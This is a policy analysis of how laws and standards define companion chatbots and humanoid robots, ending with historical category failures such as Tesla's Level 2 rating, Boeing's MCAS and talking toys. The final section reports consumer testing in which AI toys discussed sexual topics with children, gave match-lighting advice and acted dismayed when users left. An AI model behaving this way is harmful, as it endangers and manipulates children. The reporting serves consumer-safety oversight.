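Because the ban requires significant harm, it is hard to use against companion chatbots. Tom's depression in the earlier example is serious enough, but a regulator would have to connect it to the chatbot's technique. New York's law avoids this difficulty for minors by banning the technique itself, though this also bans some harmless uses.

| Rule | What puts a system under it | Main duties | Main limits |
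|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Human-like responses, capacity to meet social needs, ability to sustain a relationship | Notice if people could be misled; suicide protocol; reminders for known minors | Excludes single-purpose business bots, narrow game bots, simple voice devices |
| New York, 2025 law | Design that simulates a relationship through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Notice at the start and every three hours; self-harm protocol | Excludes customer service, internal tools, and tools mainly designed and marketed for efficiency or research |
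| New York, 2026 law | Any ongoing, adaptive conversation with generative AI | No "unsafe" features for minors; age checks | Excludes internal tools, and service or research tools that cannot discuss anything else |
| China, 2026 measures | Simulated human traits and sustained emotional interaction | Limits on model behaviour | Covers only services offered to the public |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Direct interaction with people | Tell people it is AI | No duty if this is obvious |
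| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation, or exploitation of vulnerable people | Ban | Requires actual or likely significant harm |

### Robots with bodies

Long before these laws, in 2010, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds much of Britain's robotics research, helped convene a workshop that produced five principles of robotics. The fourth is that robots are manufactured artefacts, that nobody should design them deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and that "their machine nature should be transparent". According to the commentary, robots may give an impression of intelligence or feeling, since a robot pet may comfort someone who can't keep a real one. It also describes a risk that, once the owner is attached, the manufacturer could invent needs for the robot that cost the owner money. Owners should therefore be able to find out what the robot really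 is.

BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots first published in 2016, makes this idea practical for designers. It treats deception and unnecessary human likeness as ethical hazards that designers should identify and reduce, as they would a sharp edge or an exposed wire. The standard is voluntary, and the EPSRC principles are not law either.

The closest binding rule is Article 50, which applies to AI systems with or without a body. It is narrower and less demanding than the British principle. A metal robot with a screen for a face is obviously a machine, so its provider need not tell anyone that it is one. If the robot is designed to sigh at bedtime to sell an upgrade, Article 50 doesn't require the provider to tell the owner that either. Article 5 could cover such a design if it caused significant harm.

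The American definitions cover a robot if it talks. SB 243 requires a natural language interface, and New York's 2025 law requires a dialogue, so both would probably apply to a talking companion robot. An early draft of California's moratorium on chatbot toys, the California State Senate's *Companion Chat Bots in Toys* (2025), borrowed the SB 243 definition. Neither SB 243 nor the New York law covers the robotic seal that elderly patients pet, which responds to touch and makes animal noises. That omission may be harmless, because the seal cannot give advice about suicide, but a company could exploit someone's affection for it as easily as for a chatbot, for example by making it whimper until the owner renews a subscription.

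### Three systems under the definitions

Suppose Mira uses a general-purpose assistant for spreadsheets at work and talks to it about her divorce in the evenings. As the committee reads it, California's definition covers the assistant. The trade groups had objected that people are less likely to mistake a general-purpose model for a person than a realistic character. The committee replied that the bill was about emotional relationships, and mentioned a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT after asking it to act like a neglectful boyfriend. The productivity exclusion doesn't apply, because people don't use the assistant only for productivity. New York's 2025 law probably doesn't cover it, since a company can argue that the assistant is primarily designed and marketed for research and efficiency.

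California's approach is better for Mira, and she is not unusual, since many people in the British trial had also turned to general-purpose assistants for support. The drawback is that the duties also cover a colleague who uses the assistant only for pivot tables. For an adult who knows she is talking to a machine, this drawback is small, because the company has to keep a suicide protocol in the background that she may never notice.

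The next system, a phone company's customer service bot called Rosie, has a friendly voice, remembers that one customer has a dog, and asks after it when he rings about his bill. Rosie resembles a person more than Mira's assistant does, but SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service. *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that much depends on the word "only" and warns that the definition may cover shopping assistants that remember preferences, bank bots that help with financial stress, and "study buddy" bots that encourage students.

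Suppose the customer starts telling Rosie about his late wife. The company has changed nothing, but the customer has found a new use for the bot. It isn't clear whether Rosie is still "used only for customer service", because the statute doesn't say whose use counts. New York's 2026 law has a better test, because its exclusion covers only bots that are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". An official can check this in a minute by asking Rosie about grief. The test also gives the company a clear choice between limiting Rosie to phone bills and accepting the duties that come with broader conversation.

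The last system is a talking kitchen speaker that sets timers and reports the weather. California excludes it, and under Article 50 its maker can probably argue that a plastic cylinder is obviously not a person. If an update connects the speaker to a language model and it begins to console its owner after bad days, it produces outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. It then loses its exclusion and may well become a companion chatbot, though its hardware is unchanged. This is sensible, but the exclusion adds little, because a speaker that cannot sustain a relationship would hardly have met the definition anyway. The exclusion may mainly serve to reassure makers of simple devices.

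### Lobbying over the definitions

The definition determines who has to comply, so companies have put much of their effort into it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Eleven states had passed laws by June 2026, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), and Hawaii followed by July.

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but differed from it in similar ways. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have let companies such as Google and Meta avoid the duties for popular products. The bills also limited the terms on which victims could sue, and some left enforcement entirely to the state's attorney general. They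 applied the extra rules for children only in narrow circumstances. Hawaii's bill, for example, applied them only when the company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor.

Google publicly supported the Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona bills, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, accused technology lobbyists of supplying whole bills and then using other groups to create an appearance of local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors responded to Transformer's questions about Google's role.

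Public records show that Google supported and tried to amend some of these bills, which is ordinary lobbying, but not that Google wrote them. The shared exemptions are stronger evidence of coordination than the shared structure, because drafters could have copied the structure, but not the exemptions, from Oregon's law.

It matters more whether the exemption is a good one. In *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) group the Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona bills with others that define chatbots by whether the public can reach them and then exclude many kinds, including embedded features and voice assistants. Exempting embedded features makes sense for a help button in tax software, but a teenager can confide in a chatbot inside a messaging app just as easily as in one with its own website. A chatbot's location doesn't affect how human it seems, what it can do or how much harm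 it can cause. Lawmakers could have spared the tax software by using New York's test and exempting chatbots that cannot discuss other subjects.

Safety advocates complained that companies could avoid learning a user's age. Bagchi also objected to the rules on minors, but for the opposite reason, arguing that even Hawaii's wording might push companies into checking ages or collecting too much data about their users. Both are right about the trade-off. A rule that depends on what companies know about a user's age gives them a reason not to find out, and New York prevents that by making companies check everyone's age.

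Industry has also complained that definitions are too broad. Assembly Bill 1064, which Newsom vetoed on the day he signed SB 243, would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* quotes Adam Kovacevich, head of the Chamber of Progress, on the bill's definition: "You'd be hard-pressed to find an AI tool that doesn't fit". Newsom similarly warned in his veto that the bill could unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors.

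Kovacevich's point about breadth was much stronger against AB 1064 than the trade groups' similar complaint was against SB 243. A definition that wrongly covers an algebra tutor does little harm if it only requires a notice, but much more if it bars every child from using the tutor. Consistent with this, OpenAI supported SB 1119, which added duties but, in OpenAI's words, allowed "continued access to useful AI tools".

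### Whether the duties follow resemblance or relationship

California's trade groups argued in 2025 that SB 243 was unnecessary because a 2018 state law already dealt with deceptive bots. That law bars people from using an online bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote, but anyone who discloses the bot is not liable. The committee replied that the focus of SB 243 was "not just deception" but "emotional entanglement". Padilla, the bill's author, likewise cited the Florida teenager in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, who he said had formed an unhealthy emotional attachment to a chatbot.

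The duties to disclose AI do depend on human resemblance. SB 243 requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would be misled, and Article 50 lifts the duty when it is obvious that the machine is an AI. No relationship with the machine is necessary. The committee describes a customer service bot from Bland AI that was easily made to pose as a human in a mock call from a dermatology office. A patient might speak to such a bot once, for two minutes, and still have a good claim to know what it is.

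A user's relationship with a system, or the system's capacity for one, triggers requirements for break reminders and bans on emotional manipulation. Human resemblance matters because it makes attachment easier. Washington State's law, for example, restricts chatbots from "mimicking romantic partnership" with minors, or from soliciting purchases by presenting them as necessary to keep the relationship going, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. It would not apply to a human-like voice that only read out train times.

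The suicide protocol fits neither trigger well. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, such protocols appeared only in companion chatbot bills in 2025, while broader chatbot laws such as Maine's required only disclosure. But someone may mention suicide to a homework chatbot they feel no attachment to, and a crisis number would be just as useful there. Lawmakers seem to have recognized this. All twelve state laws that Eichen and Leong compare share a structure that typically includes controls on self-harm for every user, and Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply their rules to publicly available chatbots that primarily simulate human conversation, whether or not users form a relationship with them. The argument against extending the duty further is privacy. An operator has to analyse what people write to notice that someone is in danger, so covering more chatbots means monitoring more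 conversations that have nothing to do with self-harm.

New York's 2026 law has gone furthest in dropping human resemblance as the test for which systems are covered, while still regulating it. The law covers any conversational system and requires the operator to remove human-like behaviour when the user is a child. This avoids disputes about whether a particular product is a companion, but it may lead to constitutional disputes, because the law restricts what a program can say and American courts have not settled whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech.

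## Do humanoid robots need a legal category of their own?

The chatbot laws address how a machine's human manner affects people's feelings. Humanoid robots also raise the question of whether a roughly human shape makes a machine more likely to injure someone. If it does, safety law has a reason to mention that shape explicitly.

### What happens when someone cuts the power

When someone presses the emergency stop on a factory robot arm, the motors lose power and the brakes lock the joints, so the arm stays where it is. A two-legged robot stays upright the way a standing person does, by constantly making small corrections, so it falls over if its motors lose power. The same kind of emergency stop could make it fall on a nearby worker.

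A category 0 emergency stop cuts a machine's power immediately, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest before cutting power. Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot from Agility Robotics, has a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, its motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling.

This works only while the robot can still balance. Someone who presses the button has probably just seen the robot do something odd, and the cause may be a fault in the same sensor or program the robot needs to come to rest safely. No kind of stop helps much if a knee joint breaks.

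Companies therefore also try to keep people out of the way. At one car-parts factory, Digit worked behind a plexiglass barrier because it could not detect people nearby. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, monitors its surroundings for people and then avoids them, stops or sits down. The headline is an example of the emotional responses to robots described earlier, but sitting down makes physical sense because a seated robot has less far to fall.

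### How hard a humanoid falls

An earlier Digit stood about 1.75 metres tall and weighed about 65 kilograms. Suppose it goes rigid and topples like a pole hinged at its feet, with its weight spread evenly from top to bottom. Its centre of mass starts at half its height, 0.875 metres, and ends at the floor. The energy of the fall is

E = m × g × h/2 = 65 × 9.8 × 0.875 ≈ 560 joules

where m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height. The top of the robot reaches the floor at √(3gh), or about 7 metres per second (26 kilometres an hour).

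In *Biomechanics of Skull Fracture*, Yoganandan and colleagues (1995) applied force to twelve human cadaver heads until the skulls broke. The heads absorbed between 14 and 68.5 joules before breaking. The robot's fall releases about eight times the highest figure.

Much of that energy would go into the floor and the robot itself, but an eighth of it, concentrated on the head, would be enough to break the strongest skull in the experiment. A robot that hits a bystander after leaning 30 degrees has released only about 75 joules, compared with about 270 if it lands on a kneeling person's head, 0.9 metres above the floor. Real robots may also crumple at the knees instead of toppling stiffly, which would soften the blow. But Digit 5 can repeatedly lift 50 pounds (23 kilograms), and a load of that weight held a metre up would add another 220 joules.

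The same formula gives very different results for machines of different sizes. Apart from the first, the machines in this table are hypothetical.

| Machine | Mass | Height | Energy of a full fall | Falls if the power fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Digit | 65 kg | 1.75 m | 560 J | Yes |
| Child-sized humanoid | 30 kg | 1.3 m | 190 J | Yes |
| Toy humanoid | 2 kg | 0.4 m | 4 J | Yes |
| Pole-shaped robot balancing on two wheels | 65 kg | 1.75 m | 560 J | Yes |
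| Humanoid torso on a wide, heavy base | 65 kg | 1.75 m | 560 J, if something tips it over | No |

The toy looks as human as Digit but is nearly harmless, while the pole on wheels looks nothing like a person but falls as hard as Digit. A human shape still suggests danger, because a tall body on two small feet tips easily. But lawmakers can assess the danger more directly by asking whether a robot needs power to stay upright and multiplying its mass by its height, both of which an inspector can measure with scales and a tape measure.

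### Standards for balance and for use

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a safety standard whose scope depends on how a robot balances. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning that they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They can have any number of legs or wheels, so a two-legged humanoid, a robot dog and a balancing pole on wheels can all qualify. A humanoid torso on a stable base does not.

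The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, and this autonomy condition is harder to justify. A humanoid that someone steers with a joystick still balances by itself, and if it loses power it lands on a bystander as hard as one that chooses its own route. The committee may want another standard to deal with remote control, but this condition leaves out robots that pose the same danger of falling.

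In June 2026 ISO was still consulting on a committee draft of the standard, which is well short of publication. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a European version that began in January. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that a guide prepared for Robot Magazine examined five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots and found none had been published. Agility was already selling robots by then. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and likewise found that standards lag behind the technology.

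ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has made a related change. For years companies sold "collaborative robots", or cobots, as arms that could work beside people. The 2025 edition drops the term. According to its second part, quoted in Packaging News, "the term 'collaborative robot' is not used in this document" and only an application can be collaborative. The American standard ANSI/A3 R15.06 made the same change, according to Manufacturing Dive. The reason is that a worker can take foam blocks from an arm but shouldn't stand next to the same arm if the factory replaces its gripper with a knife for trimming carpet.

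ISO still classifies machines to some extent. The first part of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), was published in February 2025 and sorts robots into Class I and Class II to decide how reliable their safety controls must be. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, it also includes a test of the maximum force of Class I robots. So ISO uses what can be measured on the machine, such as force, and has the rest assessed where the machine works.

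Robots outside factories come under ISO 13482. The 2014 edition is for "personal care robots", while the revision is for the much broader category of "service robots" in personal or commercial use and includes requirements for physical contact between robots and people. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists the revision as a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, so the 2014 edition still applied then. Whether the new edition applies does not depend on human shape either. ISO also has new performance tests for walking robots, ISO 18646-5, whose title refers to robots "with legs". DIN's *Robotics* (2026) lists them as a July 2026 edition.

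### The EU Machinery Regulation

Companies can usually choose whether to follow an ISO standard, but they must comply with the EU's Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique notes that the delay to the AI Act does not postpone that date. The regulation treats a humanoid as a machine, like a forklift or a press. Its general requirements already include a rule that an emergency stop must halt the danger without creating additional risks, so a stop that made a 65-kilogram robot fall on a bystander would be hard to defend.

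The regulation has a stricter category for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. An independent body must assess these before the machine goes on sale, even if the maker has followed every relevant standard. The maker must also ensure that a self-evolving control system keeps the machine within its defined task and movement space.

Suppose the home humanoid in the liability example, which learned to pull harder, uses machine learning to decide how much force is safe. An independent body then has to examine that function. If a fixed limiter caps the robot's force instead, the robot can still learn how to help its owner out of a chair, and the stricter procedure may not apply because the learning is not part of the safety function. Makers can therefore avoid the category by keeping learned behaviour out of the safety controls, which makes the robot safer.

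The wording is less clear for a system like Digit 5's, which uses AI to recognize people. If the maker trains the detector in advance and then freezes it, its behaviour comes from machine learning but no longer evolves. A narrow reading would leave out such a detector, even if it consistently failed to recognize people in wheelchairs.

Autonomous mobile machinery is a separate category for mobile machines with a mode in which they travel and work without an operator's constant involvement. Driverless forklifts and walking humanoids both fall into it for that reason. These machines must work in an enclosed area or be able to detect people and obstacles, and where relevant a supervisor must be able to stop them remotely.

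The regulation refers to human likeness mainly as a way for machines to communicate. Where relevant, makers must design self-evolving machines to respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or facial expressions, and to make their planned actions understandable. A face can help convey those plans, as can an arrow projected on the floor.

### China's humanoid standards

China has gone furthest in treating humanoids as a class. In August 2026 the industry ministry published a draft guide that aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028. Xinhua's *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (2026) describes humanoids as AI-driven machines that have a human-like form and abilities and can carry out complex tasks autonomously. This description combines resemblance, capability and autonomy.

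The first six national standards take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements, and the sixth covers simulated testing. At least two, on motion control and object handling, are voluntary, according to 金融界's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准* (2026).

Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives many of the figures. A humanoid should update the readings of its joints and posture at least 200 times a second, walk at 1 metre per second or faster without a load, and succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm, or 85% if the object is soft or fragile. E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing centre that led the drafting of the motion-control part, says such figures are minimums, not upper limits. They mostly measure quality, and they allow comparison of products whose makers previously counted success in different ways.

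The best-known safety figure is a recommended top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. At that speed a 65-kilogram robot has about 8 joules of kinetic energy (half its mass times its speed squared), roughly a seventieth of the energy of its fall. The limit makes bumps gentler and gives people time to move away, but it does little about falls, the danger specific to walking robots.

Another Chinese standard gives each humanoid an identity number that it keeps from manufacture to scrapping, much like the register that the European Parliament wanted in 2017. Economic Information Daily's *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (2026) quotes Yu Xiuming, of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, on the hazards behind the standard, which are battery safety, collisions with mechanical limbs and loss of control. A wheeled warehouse robot with an arm poses the same hazards, and an identity number would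 be just as useful on it after an accident.

The Chinese category can be defended on practical grounds. Xinhua reports that the robots inspecting electricity substations mostly run on wheels or tracks, and that wheeled robots cannot reach about 30% of the inspection points. A buyer who needs a robot for stairs, handles and ladders built for people can reasonably ask for one with a human body plan. China had more than 140 companies making humanoid robots in 2025, and a standard helps the buyer choose. This is a reason to define a type of product, but a much weaker reason to base safety duties on that type.

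A buyer also can't tell from the word "humanoid" whether a robot can fall over. Dobot, which helped draft two of the six standards, sells both Atom, which walks on two legs, and Atom W, a "wheeled humanoid". If Atom W has a stable base, the two need different rules for emergency stops. If lawmakers limited "humanoid" to machines with legs, the category would separate the two robots correctly for rules about falls, but it would exclude Atom W from any rules about humanoids' arms.

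### American security laws

American lawmakers single out humanoids mainly because of where they are made. U.S. Senators Bill Cassidy and Chris Coons introduced the *Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025* to reduce the national security risk from humanoids produced in certain countries. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would bar federal agencies from buying or using these robots, and it defines a humanoid as an autonomous or semi-autonomous machine that has AI and a human-like body and can do human-like tasks and process natural language.

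Each of those conditions gives a maker a way to avoid coverage. A Chinese robot dog that carries cameras through a government building is not covered, and neither is a humanoid that takes its orders from a tablet instead of by voice. It is unclear whether a wheeled machine with a human torso and arms has a "human-like body structure". Someone worried about spying would care about cameras, microphones, network connections and remote updates, which all of these machines could have.

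Four months later, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer introduced a bill with a much better fit. The U.S. Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) covers any "unmanned ground vehicle system" made by a company from a covered country, including devices that can move on the ground and operate at a distance from a human operator, whether they follow commands or respond to sensors. The bill mentions humanoids only as one example, so deleting the word would change almost nothing. KSL's *US lawmakers to introduce bill to ban government use of Chinese robots* nevertheless opens by calling it a ban on humanoid robots.

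This definition covers a Chinese robot vacuum cleaner in a federal office. That would be too broad for a rule about injuries, but a vacuum cleaner with a camera and a map of the office could plausibly be used for spying.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorizes devices that use radio, acted before Congress did. According to *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots* (Chia, 2026), the FCC barred imports of new foreign-made "advanced robots", including humanoids and four-legged machines, on 28 July 2026, though models it had already authorized can still be sold. The headlines again mentioned only humanoids.

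The GUARD Act on robot imports, which is unrelated to the bill of the same name on AI companions for minors, would also list certain humanoid and four-legged robots. Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026) quotes its sponsor, John Moolenaar, on hidden access for espionage and on subsidized Chinese companies flooding the market. The second worry is about trade, and the word "humanoid" is useful there because it identifies an industry that the United States does not want to lose. At a hearing in July, one industry witness stressed that the market for humanoids and four-legged robots was still new, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026). A trade rule can reasonably name a product, as a tariff names dolls, but that doesn't help a safety inspector identify which robots are dangerous.

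### One robot in several places

A humanoid category could fix one weakness in the ISO drafts, which is that the standard covering a robot can change when the public is let in. Suppose a supermarket buys a 65-kilogram humanoid to restock its shelves. ISO 25785-1 applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it would presumably cover the robot at night. When the store opens, the service robot standard applies instead. The robot weighs the same and falls the same way, but there may now be a toddler next to it. A law on humanoids could cover the robot day and night, and later in somebody's home, so the shopkeeper would not have to work out which standard applies.

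Some of the rules should change when the supermarket opens at nine o'clock, because it can train its night staff to keep their distance from the robot but cannot train its customers. Differences like this are the reason for ISO's move to "collaborative application". The test for whether the robot is dangerous when its power fails should stay the same. Lawmakers could apply that test in every setting to any robot above a certain mass and height that needs power to stay upright, and set stricter conditions where the public is present. Such a rule would also cover the balancing pole on wheels, which a humanoid law would miss, and a maker could not avoid it by making the robot look less human, for example by leaving off the head.

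Human shape may still mislead people in ways that cause injuries. A customer may step behind a humanoid whose head is turned towards her, assuming it has seen her, when its cameras are in its chest. This is plausible, although the evidence that faces change how people treat machines is weak. If accident records show such injuries, the remedy would be a rule that a robot's eyes must not suggest it can see where it can't. That rule should apply equally to a delivery cart with a cartoon face.

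## Where have legal categories misjudged the danger?

Most rules for humanoid robots are too new for anyone to know how well they sort machines by danger. Older legal categories have a longer record, but it is uneven, because underestimating a danger leaves victims and often leads to an official investigation, while overestimating one may result only in paperwork or a product that nobody built. The well-documented failures are therefore mostly underestimates, and they are better evidence of how categories fail than of how often they do.

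### Sophia, a citizen of Saudi Arabia

The clearest false alarm caused by human resemblance is the citizenship that Saudi Arabia gave the robot Sophia in October 2017. It was announced through the robot's speaker during a panel at an investment conference in Riyadh. Business Wire's press release, *Saudi Arabia First Country to Grant a Robot Citizenship* (2017), calls Sophia "lifelike", and according to DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* (2017), the robot's silicone face can reportedly mimic 62 human expressions.

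Dezeen (2017) reported that nobody discussed the details of Sophia's citizenship and that it was unclear whether the robot would have the same rights as human citizens. According to Al Diyar (2017), Saud Qahtani, an adviser to the royal court, called the grant a symbolic gesture to present Neom, a planned city with a $500 billion budget.

Making Sophia a citizen was a mistake, but it did no known harm because the status carried no real rights or duties. If it had, Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong company that built Sophia, might have needed the robot's consent to switch it off or export it. A test based on any of autonomy, capability or power to cause harm would have excluded Sophia, which chats on stage and does not stand out on any of these measures. But a robot that did stand out would not have had a good claim to citizenship either.

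### Driver assistance and the attentive driver

Rules for self-driving cars usually start at Level 3 on SAE International's scale, so they don't cover Level 2, where the driver still has to watch the road. In California, a company that tests a car at Level 3 or above on public roads needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles and must report collisions. Tesla told the department that Full Self-Driving, its most advanced feature, was at Level 2, which kept the feature outside those rules.

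The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began collecting reports of crashes at Level 2 and above in 2021. It asked companies to report almost every crash at Level 3 and above, but only the more serious ones at Level 2, such as those that killed someone or set off an airbag. Its first figures, published in June 2022, covered about ten months. Companies reported 130 crashes at Level 3 and above, of which 108 injured nobody. They reported 392 crashes at Level 2, of which 273 involved Teslas. Six people died in the Level 2 crashes.

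Nobody could turn these counts into crash rates, because there were far more Level 2 cars on the road and NHTSA did not know how far they had driven. But they are an example of an autonomy trigger raising false alarms, since the stricter duty mostly produced reports of minor bumps. This may not have been a mistake, since a regulator has good reason to watch a new technology closely, and if it was, it imposed little burden because the duty was only to file a report.

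NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which closed in April 2024, is better evidence of misjudged danger. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and found a pattern in 467. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard. They also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which requires the driver to watch the road, so on paper the driver was doing so in every one of these crashes. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings through a software update. NHTSA then opened a second inquiry into whether the update had worked, because crashes had continued.

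California's DMV acted against the names instead. On 16 December 2025, it adopted an administrative law judge's finding that Tesla had used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly, as announced in its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge wrote that the naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

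The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* explains that the department reduced the penalty and gave the company time to change its marketing. In February 2026 the DMV decided that Tesla had done enough and did not suspend its licence to sell cars. Tesla now adds "supervised" when it refers to Full Self-Driving and has stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing, according to ClickOrlando's *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026).

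The ruling made the label match the category, but the cars drive as they did before and are still Level 2. It is unclear whether a driver who reads "supervised" on a website will be watching the road months later.

Capability would have been a better trigger here. A driver has to keep paying attention when a feature only keeps the car in its lane, but he comes to feel unneeded when it can manage a whole commute on most days. His supervision therefore becomes a weaker safeguard as the feature improves. A regulator could also have used autonomy, but only by measuring how long drivers actually leave the car to drive itself, which the car can record, rather than how long the manual allows. Power to cause harm would not have separated these cars from others, because a Tesla weighs the same with the feature off.

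### The hazard rating of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both planes were Boeing 737-8s, a version of the 737 MAX, and the crashes killed 346 people in total. The dates and times come from the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

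Both accidents involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too high, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. The sensor reading was wrong on both flights.

American aviation rules sort failures by how bad their consequences would be and require worse ones to be rarer. A "major" failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one about once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one about once in a billion. No single fault is allowed to cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major.

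A fleet of 350 planes that each fly nine hours a day reaches 100,000 hours in about a month, so under this rating the rules would have tolerated the failure roughly once a month. That is reasonable if pilots correct it in a few seconds and carry on, as Boeing assumed they would. But the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a simulator test in which Boeing's own test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic.

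Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. It first designed the system for high speeds, where it could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, then extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Indonesia's accident investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests for the hazard rating had never included the full 2.5-degree movement. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it, and Boeing had reasoned that several activations would be no worse than one. The list of safety issues in the FAA's (2022) review summary begins with the use of a single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the tail.

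The FAA had asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had approved the system. The panel, which included NASA and aviation authorities from other countries, delivered its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), that October. It found that Boeing's engineers had not considered MCAS "new or novel", and that Boeing had added the low-speed values during flight testing without adequately evaluating the worst cases (Bellamy 2019). Boeing's description of the system to the FAA did not fully detail when MCAS activated and how far it could push the nose down, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. The FAA had delegated too much of the work to Boeing, and no one had evaluated MCAS as a complete function, according to the summary in AVweb's *Review Panel*.

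A category based on power to cause harm can still misjudge the danger. Boeing's hazard rating was based on harm, but it failed because it relied on a guess about how pilots would behave and because the machine changed after people had formed their view of it. If Boeing had redone the rating with the larger tail movement, the faulty sensor and a confused crew, it would probably have reached a higher category, which would have required a second sensor or something equivalent.

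A category based on autonomy would instead have depended on whether software can repeatedly move a flight control when no pilot has asked for it, as MCAS plainly could. An extra duty to tell pilots about any such function would have been valuable, since Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. But the same rule would also cover the yaw damper, which makes small rudder corrections by itself throughout an ordinary flight. Requiring a full review of both would have been unnecessary for the damper, while requiring only a page in the manual would have taken almost no effort.

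The rating also stayed in place after the first crash. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on the software, and did not ground the planes until three days after the second crash.

### Toys that talk

US law classifies a teddy bear for young children as a toy whether or not it can hold a conversation. An accredited laboratory must test it against a federal standard for hazards such as small parts, sharp edges, lead and flammable materials, but does not test what a talking bear tells a child.

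For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four toys with built-in chatbots on behalf of the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. The toys were a stuffed rocket, a teddy bear called Kumma, a robot called Miko 3 and a small plastic robot, and companies marketed them for children between 3 and 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Some of the toys would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth or advise a child where to find matches or knives, and some acted dismayed when the user said it was time to leave.

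Kumma, an AI toy bear, was the worst. Combs (2025) reports that it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and held sexually explicit conversations for more than ten minutes. The length matters because a tester who asked only a few questions might have found nothing wrong. In ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns*, Teresa Murray contrasts this with an ordinary defect: "If a toy breaks, we know it right away". Parents are much less likely to notice a problem in a conversation they did not hear.

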